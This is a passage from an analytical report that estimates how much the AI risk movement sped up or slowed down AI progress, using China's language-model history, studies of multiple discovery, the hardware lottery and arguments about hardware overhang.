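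Anthropic's decision not to release Claude before ChatGPT probably had more effect. Ngo calls it laudable, though he criticises the company on most other points. If Anthropic had released its chatbot in the summer of 2022, the boom could have started three to five months earlier. But the release might not have set off a boom, since Anthropic was little known and Character.AI's launch that September didn't cause one. If those two outcomes were equally likely, the expected delay is about two months. Anthropic continued its own research on Claude in the meantime. News of the chatbot also reportedly made OpenAI hurry, which would have reduced the effect of Anthropic's restraint.

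Delays like these are very unlikely to have made AI development slower than it would have been without the movement, because Claude probably wouldn't have existed in either counterfactual and OpenAI might not have existed. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up some of the lead they had created when they held back their models.

### Research that people kept quiet or avoided

Some people in the movement tried to slow the whole field by keeping ideas to themselves. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a particular reason to publish them. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay that criticises this kind of caution, quotes an insider who came to think MIRI had been too secretive. It also quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who thought that after about 2016 DeepMind had deliberately stopped making general AI look exciting. For example, he said DeepMind could have made far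 more fuss about AlphaStar, its program for playing the video game StarCraft.

*What just happened?* gives the most concrete case. An independent researcher known as Janus realised that language models do better on hard problems if they write out their reasoning first. According to Ngo, she knew this more than a year before it became common knowledge, but didn't publicise it widely because she worried about speeding up AI. Google researchers published the technique in January 2022. Her caution may have delayed its spread by some months, but probably not by the whole year, because other users of GPT-3 had noticed the same thing.

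*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that when worried people stay out of AI research, the field slows slightly and loses much of its concern about risk. It doesn't say how much the field slows, but headcounts from 2022 allow a rough estimate. About 100 people worked on safety that year, and more than 100,000 worked on capabilities. If all 100 safety researchers had worked on capabilities for five years, they would have added about 0.1% to the total effort, or roughly two days of progress. If each had been as productive as 20 average researchers, the gain would have been about five weeks. This estimate leaves out people who avoided AI altogether, because nobody has counted them.

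### The balance

Assuming the three laboratories would have existed anyway, RLHF brought popular chatbots forward by about three months and Anthropic's caution delayed them by about two. The net effect is close to zero, and because both figures are guesses, it could be either a speed-up or a delay.

Safety research and caution more likely sped up the underlying research slightly than slowed it. RLHF made language models more profitable, which brought in money for larger ones, and the laboratories kept using and studying the models they held back from release. The net gain is probably between a few weeks and three months. Most of that shouldn't be added to the year or two by which OpenAI may have brought chatbots forward, because the two overlap.

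## What does China show, where the movement had little influence?

China comes closer than any other country to showing how deep learning develops without an AI risk movement. In the 2010s it had large technology companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and able researchers who read the same papers as everyone else. Until October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, Chinese companies could buy the same Nvidia hardware as American ones. But hardly any of their founders or investors feared AI. If progress didn't depend on people with that fear, China should have advanced on about the same schedule as the United States.

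Some of the movement's ideas reached China. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) describes a book from Tencent's research institute that called for "controlling spells" for AI and had a chapter on the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of guidelines from a Future of Life Institute conference. But the book came out in 2017, when Chinese companies had already been investing heavily for years, and other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such concerns. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 large models that Chinese developers released between 2020 and 2022. The papers or announcements for 12 of them discussed ethics or governance, mostly bias, misuse and the environmental cost of training. These worries might change how a company releases a model, but they would be unlikely to lead anyone to found a rival laboratory.

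### Faces and voices

Chinese companies built a large industry on speech and image recognition without the movement's help. Their software matched people at recognising speech some months before Microsoft's did, according to ImpactAlpha's *Will robots' first language be Chinese?* In 2017, the last year of the ImageNet contest, Chinese teams won two of the three main categories. In *Issue 52* of the newsletter Import AI, Clark gives the best error rate for labelling photographs that year as 2.25%, from a network trained in 20 hours on 64 Nvidia cards. Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, adds that companies often enter such contests only when they want publicity, so the results are a rough guide to who was ahead.

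Investors were just as keen. The Hong Kong face-recognition company SenseTime raised $410 million in 2017, more than three times what Anthropic raised in its first round four years later. Ding reports that China gained more AI companies and more AI investment from 2014 to 2016 than in all earlier years combined. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, writes in *AI Superpowers* that Chinese investors supplied 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, overtaking Americans for the first time.

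Chinese companies had ordinary reasons to invest. SenseTime's customers included Huawei and the phone company China Mobile, and the government wanted software that could follow people on street cameras. Chinese companies did build on AlexNet, but the movement played no part in creating AlexNet either. Speech and vision are therefore a fairly clean comparison, and China kept up with the United States in both.

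In general AI, however, no Chinese laboratory in 2017 was doing work comparable to DeepMind's or OpenAI's. In July of that year Clark listed the laboratories set up to pursue it: DeepMind, Vicarious, OpenAI, a company co-founded by Jürgen Schmidhuber, and a new group of about 100 people at Microsoft. None was Chinese, though Clark could have missed one. So a country with nearly half the world's venture funding for AI had spent it on products, but most American investors had done the same. The American and British lead in general AI came from a few small groups, so it could be partly luck.

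### What AlphaGo changed in Beijing

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had a clearer effect on the Chinese government than on Western investors. According to CNAS (2017), two professors who advised the government on AI told the New York Times that AlphaGo's victories had spurred politicians to invest. They compared the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 to the launch of Sputnik. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan. Under the plan, China was to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). By 2030 its core AI industry was to produce more than 1 trillion yuan a year, about $150 billion.

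Lee points out that the plan came less than two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie. That match can't have mattered much, because officials had already made "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" a national megaproject in February. The earlier match against Lee Sedol had more time to influence them, but some of the planning had begun without it:

- **2012:** The Ministry of Science and Technology issued a five-year plan for smart manufacturing, as the Wilson Center (2017) notes.
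- **2015:** The government began "Internet Plus", a programme to modernise industry that soon included a three-year AI plan.
- **April 2016:** Three ministries published a robotics plan, too soon after the match in March to have been a response to it.

CFR's *Beijing's AI Strategy* adds that several ministries, provinces and cities had AI policies before the national plan, and that companies may have been ahead of all of them. The city of Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry a month before the plan. Ding concludes that the plan mainly formalised work already under way. AlphaGo probably made the plan more ambitious and brought it forward by about a year. Without DeepMind, another Go program would probably have given officials a similar shock between 2017 and 2019.

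The plan called for research on swarms of machines, brain-inspired AI, and systems that combine people and computers. It also called for computers to understand language better, but didn't propose training ever larger language models to achieve this. According to the plan, China already led the world in recognising speech and images, but lacked "major original results" in basic theory and core algorithms.

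The state-backed laboratories that opened around this time probably mattered more for language models. Peng Cheng Lab opened in Shenzhen in March 2018, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened that November. Ding and Xiao write that BAAI appears to be China's most ambitious project explicitly aimed at general AI. Both laboratories helped build large language models in 2021. DeepMind may therefore have slightly sped up Chinese language models by alarming the Chinese government. But other people were already pressing for such laboratories, so the gain was probably no more than a few months.

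### Following GPT-3

Ding and Xiao call CPM, a 2.6-billion-parameter language model from BAAI and Tsinghua University, China's first large model of its kind. It appeared in December 2020, when Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had all already published larger ones. Much bigger Chinese models soon followed:

| Date | Model | Main developers | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
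| May 2020 | GPT-3, for comparison | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| December 2020 | CPM | BAAI, Tsinghua University | 2.6 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| April 2021 | PLUG | Alibaba | 27 billion | 3.6 × 10²² |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab | 207 billion | 5.8 × 10²² |
| July 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 | Baidu | 10 billion | About 2 × 10²² |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 billion | 3.5 × 10²³ |
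| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

China caught up with GPT-3 in number of parameters in 11 months, but took more than 16 months to catch up in training compute, which is a better guide to ability. The compute figures come from Ding and Xiao, except the one for ERNIE 3.0, which is calculated using the rule of six operations per parameter for every word fragment.

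Huawei's team was openly following OpenAI. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) called GPT-3 revolutionary and based their choice of design partly on it. They wanted a Chinese equivalent because OpenAI gave only limited access to GPT-3 and had trained it mainly on English. They filtered nearly 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes and trained three models, the largest on 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend processors. The larger models predicted Chinese text better, with perplexity falling from 19.3 for the smallest to 17.7 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 15.6 for the largest, so Huawei had evidence that scaling worked in Chinese too.

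But Huawei didn't finish training its largest model. Partway through, the team moved half the processors to other experiments. It stopped after about 40 billion word fragments, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion, although the model was still improving. Zeng and colleagues then tested only the two smaller models on learning tasks from a few examples, the ability that had made GPT-3 famous. Alibaba also cut its training run for PLUG, from a planned 120 days to 35. Ding and Xiao blame a shortage of computing, which is probably part of the reason. But Huawei made its own processors and chose to move half of those in the run to other work. A company as convinced of scaling as OpenAI was would probably have let the run continue.

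Wu Dao 2.0, the best-known Chinese model of 2021, was less impressive than it sounded. BAAI announced it that summer with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao explain that it was a family of separate models for text, images and other tasks, and that no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter one. Some of the largest Chinese networks of the time also used only a small part of their parameters for each word, as Google's largest had.

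Even so, Chinese companies copied GPT-3 about as fast as most American ones. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, found that DeepMind had trained a better model seven months after GPT-3, and that Meta released an equally good one after 23 months. Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer, announced Yuan 1.0 in the same month that Microsoft and Nvidia announced their 530-billion-parameter model. Cottier found that the main barrier was access to computing, and that the publicity around GPT-3 and the release of open-source tools sped up its imitators. Companies with no ties to the movement could therefore build such models after OpenAI had shown them what to copy.

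Most of China's 16-month lag probably has causes other than the movement, because China was just as far behind Google, whose language models owed little or nothing to the movement. Google published T5, which took roughly 3 × 10²² operations to train, in October 2019. In Ding and Xiao's figures, no Chinese language model reached that level until PLUG in April 2021, 18 months later. Ding's index of AI capability in 2018, which combined chips, data, research and commercial activity, gave China 17% of the world total and the United States 33%. China led only in data. Ding offered the index as a rough first attempt, but a general gap in AI capability would explain why China trailed Google as well as OpenAI.

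The movement's contribution could also be more than sixteen months, because Chinese developers had GPT-3 to copy and might have taken much longer without it. Baidu's record suggests this, since its researchers had measured the benefits of scaling in 2017, yet four years later ERNIE 3.0 had only 10 billion parameters. Knowing that larger models would be better was evidently not enough to make the company pay for one.

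### After ChatGPT

Chinese companies also waited for somebody else to show that a chatbot could be popular. In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Baidu described PLATO-XL, a conversational model with 11 billion parameters. By January 2023, outsiders could apply to use Baidu's models, but the models had attracted far less excitement than ChatGPT.

Chinese companies moved quickly after ChatGPT's release. Baidu opened testing of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, the same month that Google opened Bard to the public. The security company 360 and Alibaba had followed by 7 April, according to DataFunTalk's *Overview of Chinese Companies' ChatGPT-like Products and Large Language Model Initiatives*. By August the country had more than 80 large language models (China Daily, 2023). KrASIA's *China's Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage* divides their makers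 into internet companies, start-ups inspired by ChatGPT, and companies that had specialised in computer vision. The vision boom had therefore produced companies that could switch to language models, but they hadn't led the switch.

Regulation added to the delay. Chinese companies needed government approval before offering a chatbot to the general public, and the first eight models received it only in August 2023. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the late start to these rules. Baidu received approval about five months after testing began, and that wait is not evidence of whether the company believed in AI.

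### How far behind is China now?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI later found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The strongest open-weight models in its 2025 figures were Chinese, so China's lag may have shrunk to about four months, though the newer estimate doesn't compare countries directly.

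According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 describes the gap between American and Chinese models as having "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. But a small difference in scores can take months to make up. In December 2025 DeepSeek's newest model scored about 5% below OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index, and slightly below models that OpenAI had released nearly eight months earlier.

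scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that the lag also depends on which American model is used for comparison. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April, which suggests a lag of three months. But OpenAI released o3 on the same day as o4-mini, and it scored 146.8. No model from Alibaba, DeepSeek or the Beijing start-up Moonshot had matched that score by December. These differences are smaller than the margins of error, so the average lag over several years is more reliable than the lag between any single pair of models.

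Chinese developers got this close with much less training compute:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (operations) | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
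| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Epoch AI considers its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. But xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, with a similar score, and that difference is too large to be an error. Some of DeepSeek's efficiency came from its own inventions, such as a form of attention that needs much less memory. In an interview translated by CSET, the Chinese neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo nevertheless called R1 progress "from 1 to 100" rather than "from 0 to 1". He ranked it below breakthroughs like the transformer, though he thought such rapid development could have a larger impact.

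### Copied answers and missing chips

Part of that efficiency may have come from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This can be much cheaper than developing the same ability from scratch. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms…* *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals…* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

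If the official is right, the recent lag mainly measures how long it takes to learn from an American model after its release, and is very weak evidence of how quickly Chinese companies could have made the same progress alone. Even if distillation was only a minor factor, Chinese developers still knew which abilities were possible and which published methods had worked.

Export controls affect the comparison in the opposite direction. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. In the same interview, which ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek*, he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times the computing. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the amount they needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. By 2026 he was hoping to train on Huawei's chips. Huawei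 had set aside 16,000 of its newest processors for DeepSeek, according to leaked minutes described in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

China also has less private money for AI than the United States, where private investment reached $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Liang told investors that China spreads its resources across far too many companies building general models, while the United States has perhaps three such companies.

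Nobody knows how much each of these factors has lengthened or shortened the lag, so the seven-month average can't be corrected for them. The years from 2020 to 2022 are easier to interpret because Chinese companies could still buy the best chips, and most couldn't copy GPT-3's answers because they had no access to it. Their main advantage over companies in a world without OpenAI was knowing that GPT-3 worked.

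### Ambition without fear

Liang's history suggests that people can come to believe in general AI without the movement. He studied AI at Zhejiang University, and by 2008 he was convinced that it would change the world, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023). He went into finance instead of joining a technology company, and in 2015 he founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that traded by computer. He told Yu that AlexNet, not ChatGPT, was the great shock for people in the field. He also said he bought his chips mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do.

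Fear seems to have played no part in this. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions curiosity about AGI but not safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. The leaked minutes of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors in 2026 don't mention the dangers of AGI either. Liang is therefore a real example of a rich person who wants to build AGI and isn't worried about it, and the broad counterfactual has to include such people.

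His account may be too neat, because he gave the interview to Yu in May 2023, when he was recruiting for DeepSeek and had good reason to sound like an early believer. High-Flyer also had a business use for its chips, since by 2021 it was using machine learning throughout its trading, as CGTN (2025) reports. Liang answered that a few cards would have been enough for that. The size of his purchases supports him, since 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips is a lot for a hedge fund.

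But American laboratories influenced when Liang acted. He said that GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that AI would need a lot of computing. High-Flyer then spent 1 billion yuan on Firefly II, the computer that held those 10,000 chips. At a third of their maximum speed, the chips could have done all of GPT-3's training calculations in about four days. Yet High-Flyer began hiring for a large-model project only at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, and announced its move into large models in April 2023. Liang had the belief, the money and the chips, but he apparently needed the examples of GPT-3 and ChatGPT before he built a large language model.

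DeepMind's influence lasted too. In 2026, when an investor asked whether AI could go beyond human knowledge, Liang cited AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a translation of a recording that Liang hasn't confirmed.

Liang also had trouble raising money for research, even in 2023. The venture capitalists he spoke to wanted products soon and a way to sell their shares, much as Shane Legg had expected of such investors in 2010. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek instead, and the company took no outside money until May 2026, when it raised 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from Liang. Without a founder who was already rich, DeepSeek would probably have had to look for customers first, like its competitors.

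He thinks this was a wider problem. In the 2024 interview, he said that Chinese innovation had enough capital but lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people. He recalled that when ChatGPT came out, Chinese investors and large companies thought the gap was too big and decided to work on applications. His explanation makes DeepSeek look good, since the company presents itself as the exception, but it fits Huawei's unfinished training run.

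Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever got their confidence from their own research, so the shortage of confidence in China doesn't show that the movement supplied it in America. The movement contributed more by helping to create a laboratory where such people could spend a lot of money acting on that belief. Liang could do so without the movement because he owned a hedge fund.

### How soon might China have done it alone?

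High-Flyer's purchases allow a rough estimate of GPT-3's effect. According to Liang, the fund had 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. It reached 10,000 two years later. At the earlier rate of tenfold growth every four years, it would have reached 10,000 in 2023, so GPT-3 may have brought Firefly II forward by about two years. The fund was also growing fast, which could explain part of the jump.

Without any Western example, High-Flyer would have had the hardware for a model like GPT-3 by about 2023, but the fund might have taken some years to think of using it that way. Baidu, Huawei and BAAI could have built one first, since they were already working on language. A Chinese GPT-3 might plausibly have appeared between 2023 and 2026, but that range is a guess based mostly on High-Flyer's purchases.

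That range is later than the most likely date for Google or Microsoft, around the first half of 2022, so China does little to reduce the expected delay in a world without OpenAI. China would have mattered more if Google and Microsoft had both lost interest in scaling. Several Chinese companies, a state laboratory interested in general AI and at least one rich enthusiast would still have had the means to try, so a delay of more than about six years is very unlikely.

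## Do inventions usually arrive on time whoever pursues them?

Inventors have often arrived at the same thing independently. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines this phenomenon as two or more people producing a similar theory or invention independently, and often simultaneously. Many people conclude that an invention will arrive at about the same time whoever pursues it. If they are right, someone would have built deep learning, GPT-3 and ChatGPT at about the same dates without the AI risk movement.

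In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known list of inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently. They found 148 in histories of science and technology. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, and two chemists discovered oxygen in 1774. Ogburn argued that people can only invent by using what their culture already has, so once there were boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to build a steamboat.

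Some of the duplicates were decades or centuries apart. The list pairs Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity with that of three botanists who repeated it in 1900, and Archimedes with an engineer who worked out the same principle of hydrostatics in 1608. These cases show that somebody else can make a discovery, but not that they will make it soon. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* that critics attacked the list for being vague about what counts as the same discovery.

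The sociologist Robert Merton went further, claiming in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those with only one known discoverer (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One reason to believe this is that researchers drop a project when they hear that somebody else has finished it. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who wrote that he abandoned a set of questions after seeing other authors take them up. But Merton's claim is very hard to test, because when a discovery has only one known discoverer, a defender of the claim can always say that somebody else abandoned the same work.

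Merton was more careful than many people who cite him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that were "still poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. Merton warned that a discovery might stop being inevitable if funders, to avoid waste, paid only one group to work on each problem.

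### Counting the duplicates

A list of duplicates can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, compares studies that tried to count both:

| Field | What the researchers counted | Share with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Four sciences, 1966 | Scientists whose current project somebody else had already completed | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
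| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Proteins that separate teams were working on at the same time | 2.9% |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Lasting new technical terms that several papers introduced in the same year | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | Official disputes over who invented something first | 0.02% |

Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side, which is one way scientists share credit. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The paired papers tend to use similar words and come out close together, often one after the other in the same issue of a journal. PubMed holds 29.3 million papers, so duplicates look extremely rare by this measure. But the method misses any paper with fewer than five citations, and Clancy doesn't use it to estimate a rate.

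Kelly cites Adam Jaffe's study of patent disputes, in which both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other in 45% of cases, and within a year in 70%. We can't infer much about the usual gap from these figures, because people who invent the same thing ten years apart seldom end up in such a dispute.

Clancy also estimates how long an idea would take to appear if its first discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2% to 3% each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody has done so after 20 years. Important ideas should appear sooner because more people pursue them. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10%, a figure Clancy chose as an illustration, the chance that nobody has published it after 20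 years falls to 12%.

Famous inventions do have far more duplicates than ordinary papers. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter looked for parallel work on about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found it for 105 of them, counting efforts that produced as little as a workable description. For 72 inventions, or 38%, at least two people had succeeded or come close. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain, for example, first ran their jet engines within about a year of each other. The share hardly varied between types of invention.

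Potter started from a list of inventions that somebody did make, so he couldn't count the ones that nobody made. A statistical pattern in older lists gives some idea of how many there might be. According to Kelly, the psychologist Dean Simonton compared how many discoveries had two discoverers, three, four and so on, in a collection of 1,546 cases. The numbers fit a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce when they have many opportunities to happen. Kelly treats this as evidence of inevitability, because who makes a discovery looks almost random. But a Poisson distribution also includes discoveries that nobody makes. With an average of 0.89 successful inventors for each possible invention, the shares are:

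- **No inventor:** e^(−0.89) ≈ 41%
- **One inventor:** 0.89 × e^(−0.89) ≈ 37%
- **Two or more:** the remaining 22%

Among the inventions that exist, 22 out of every 59 would then have duplicates, which is about Potter's 38%. So his result is compatible with two out of five possible inventions (41%) failing to appear in their period. The 41% isn't a serious estimate, because the calculation assumes that every invention attracts the same effort, but it does show how many missing inventions could go unnoticed in a history of successes.

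### Ideas that waited

Neural networks took longer than most inventions to become widely used. Frank Rosenblatt built one with a single layer in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what such networks couldn't do, and for more than a decade most AI researchers preferred programs that followed written rules. Interest revived in the 1980s and then faded again. Around 2000 most machine learning researchers favoured other methods, although banks were already using Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques.

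Hooker (2020) writes in *The Hardware Lottery* that researchers invented backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, in 1963, again in 1976 and again in 1988. Convolutional networks, the type that later won the ImageNet contest, date from 1982. Yet most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Backpropagation would therefore fit well on Ogburn and Thomas's list, but it also shows that a technology with several inventors can still arrive late.

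An idea can also be available to everyone while only one group acts on it. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries separately worked out the same formula for the conditions of a nuclear chain reaction. Kelly reports that four of the teams treated it as mere theory and only two used it in their experiments, one of which went on to build the bomb. Similarly, Baidu's researchers measured the benefits of scaling in 2017, but OpenAI spent the money to scale up.

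David Manheim, who wrote *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, objects that people talk as if technology were predetermined. He points to solar and nuclear power, which he says people abandoned for a couple of decades when there was no excitement or market for them. This exaggerates the decline, because governments put a lot of money into solar research after the 1973 oil crisis, and France built most of its reactors while other countries were losing interest. But France's example supports his broader point that technology isn't predetermined, because countries with access to the same technology used it very differently.

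Energy is an imperfect comparison for language models. A nuclear reactor costs billions of dollars and needs government approval, whereas training GPT-3 cost about $5 million and required no such approval. Solar panels also had to compete with cheap coal and gas from the start. The comparison works better for chatbots in 2022, when Google had a working product and chose not to sell it.

### The hardware lottery

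Hooker argues that the wait was long because neural networks lost what she calls the hardware lottery. An idea wins this lottery when it suits the computers and software of its time, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors in the 1980s and 1990s handled one instruction after another and fetched data from memory through a single narrow channel. This made them poor at multiplying large tables of numbers, so training a network with many layers was impractical.

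Researchers had seen the problem by the early 1980s and called for machines that did many calculations at once. Several groups built special computers, but most of these suited the rule-based AI of the time, and the few chips designed for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Without a mass market, nobody could recover that money. Ordinary processors were also getting faster so quickly that a special machine could soon be obsolete.

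Video games provided the mass market for GPUs. From 2004 onwards, several research groups tried using GPUs for neural networks or for the calculations inside them. Like the inventors in Potter's sample, they had the same idea because the same cheap, suitable device had become available to all of them. By this account, the date of the deep learning boom depended mainly on demand for better video game graphics.

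The hardware lottery probably also pushed different companies towards the same designs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says it speeds up research that fits current chips and can delay research that doesn't. Transformers fit GPUs very well. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, and Hooker cites them as an idea held back because it departed from the usual approach. A company that had never heard of OpenAI would still have found that transformers were the easiest networks to enlarge.

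Hooker's argument has limits, which she partly concedes. It is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and neural networks also lacked large labelled datasets before the internet. GPUs didn't produce a boom at once, since AlexNet came eight years after the first of those experiments. Having suitable chips also doesn't determine how much anyone spends on them. Google had better hardware than OpenAI in 2019 but stopped at 11 billion parameters.

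### When somebody else steps in quickly

These cases suggest four conditions for quick replacement: many teams can do the work, they can quickly tell whether it is succeeding, they can see a profit in it, and the methods are public. Hooker borrows a principle from the opening of *Anna Karenina*, that an undertaking succeeds only if many things go right, so a single problem can make it fail. Replacement probably works similarly, so one missing condition can cause a long delay even when the other three are met.

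The ratings below are judgements based on the history, not measurements:

| Condition | Deep learning in 2012 | Large language models in 2018 | Chatbots in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many capable teams | Moderate: few experts, but several strong groups | Strong: Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Baidu and others | Moderate: several had one, though some depended on OpenAI |
| Short feedback | Strong: a week of training and a yearly contest | Moderate: small models gave hints, but new abilities needed a big one | Weak before release, strong after it |
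| Visible profit | Strong: speech, photographs and search | Weak for very large models | Weak until ChatGPT |
| Public methods | Strong: open papers, shared data and $500 cards | Strong: Google had published the transformer | Moderate: papers were public, the best models weren't |

In 2012, deep learning did well on every condition that makes an invention likely to arrive on time, except the number of experts, and even then groups in Lugano and New York had very similar image networks. Large language models, however, had no obvious way to make a profit. A manager at Google in 2018 could expect a somewhat larger model to improve search, but had no product in mind that needed one a thousand times the size of GPT-1. A company with an unusual motive could therefore make the most difference in large language models, and worry about AI was one of OpenAI's motives.

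Companies developing chatbots faced a different problem. They could learn what the public wanted only by releasing one, and those with the most to lose were afraid to. A less cautious company could have shown them the demand at almost any time after about 2021, and Character.AI and Meta both tried.

### What a base rate is worth here

Someone who knew nothing about AI should start from the general evidence, which is much less reassuring than the lists of famous duplicates. Even at Clancy's 10% a year, the average wait for a replacement is nine or ten years. The estimate in this report for GPT-3 without OpenAI is about two years. If the chance of replacement were the same every year, an average wait of two years would require:

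yearly chance = 1 − e^(−1/2) ≈ 39%

That is about four times Clancy's figure for an important idea, so the estimate needs good evidence from the history of deep learning. That history provides some, because few of the inventions in the general studies had three companies as rich as Google, Nvidia and Microsoft so close behind. Clancy's 10% is also only an illustration, and the popularity of some proteins suggests that the rate could be much higher for the most attractive problems.

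The general evidence should change the estimate for AlexNet almost not at all, because the likely replacements are known by name and had nearly the same results. It deserves more weight for GPT-3, mainly because it shows that long delays are possible. If the chance of a similar model appearing were a constant 39% each year, there would be a 22% chance of waiting more than three years. The true chance of such a wait is probably lower, perhaps 15%, because a model of GPT-3's size became cheaper to train every year and more teams could afford to try.

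## If scaling had begun later, how much of the delay would have been made up?

If scaling had begun later, deep learning would have been set back by less than the full delay, because chips and methods would have kept improving while nobody was training very large models. The disagreement over how much the AI risk movement sped up deep learning is largely about how much of the delay these improvements would have made up.

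### The overhang argument

People in the movement first discussed overhangs as a safety problem. According to *What just happened?*, overhangs came up as early as 2008 in a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, but only as a background consideration. Some people later concluded that it might be good to advance AI as quickly as possible. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the reasoning behind this view. If the smartest AI systems always need a large share of the world's computing hardware, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of them, and people have time to adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan as suicidal because researchers are still too far from knowing how to make such systems safe.

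In messages that he and Ben Pace published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Oliver Habryka claimed that the movement had a large effect on AI timelines. A LessWrong commenter replied that year by applying the same idea to the past. For the sake of argument, the commenter assumed that the movement had given AGI a ten-year head start, though they doubted it was that long. They argued that without the movement, people would still have bought graphics cards for games, and other huge industries would still have paid for better chips. As computing got cheaper, more people could have tried training a large model, until one of them convinced investors. Progress would then have been startlingly fast, and the commenter expected AGI to arrive less than 48 months later than in the real world. Four years would allow for one or two extra generations of hardware and for engineering work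 that has to be done in sequence.

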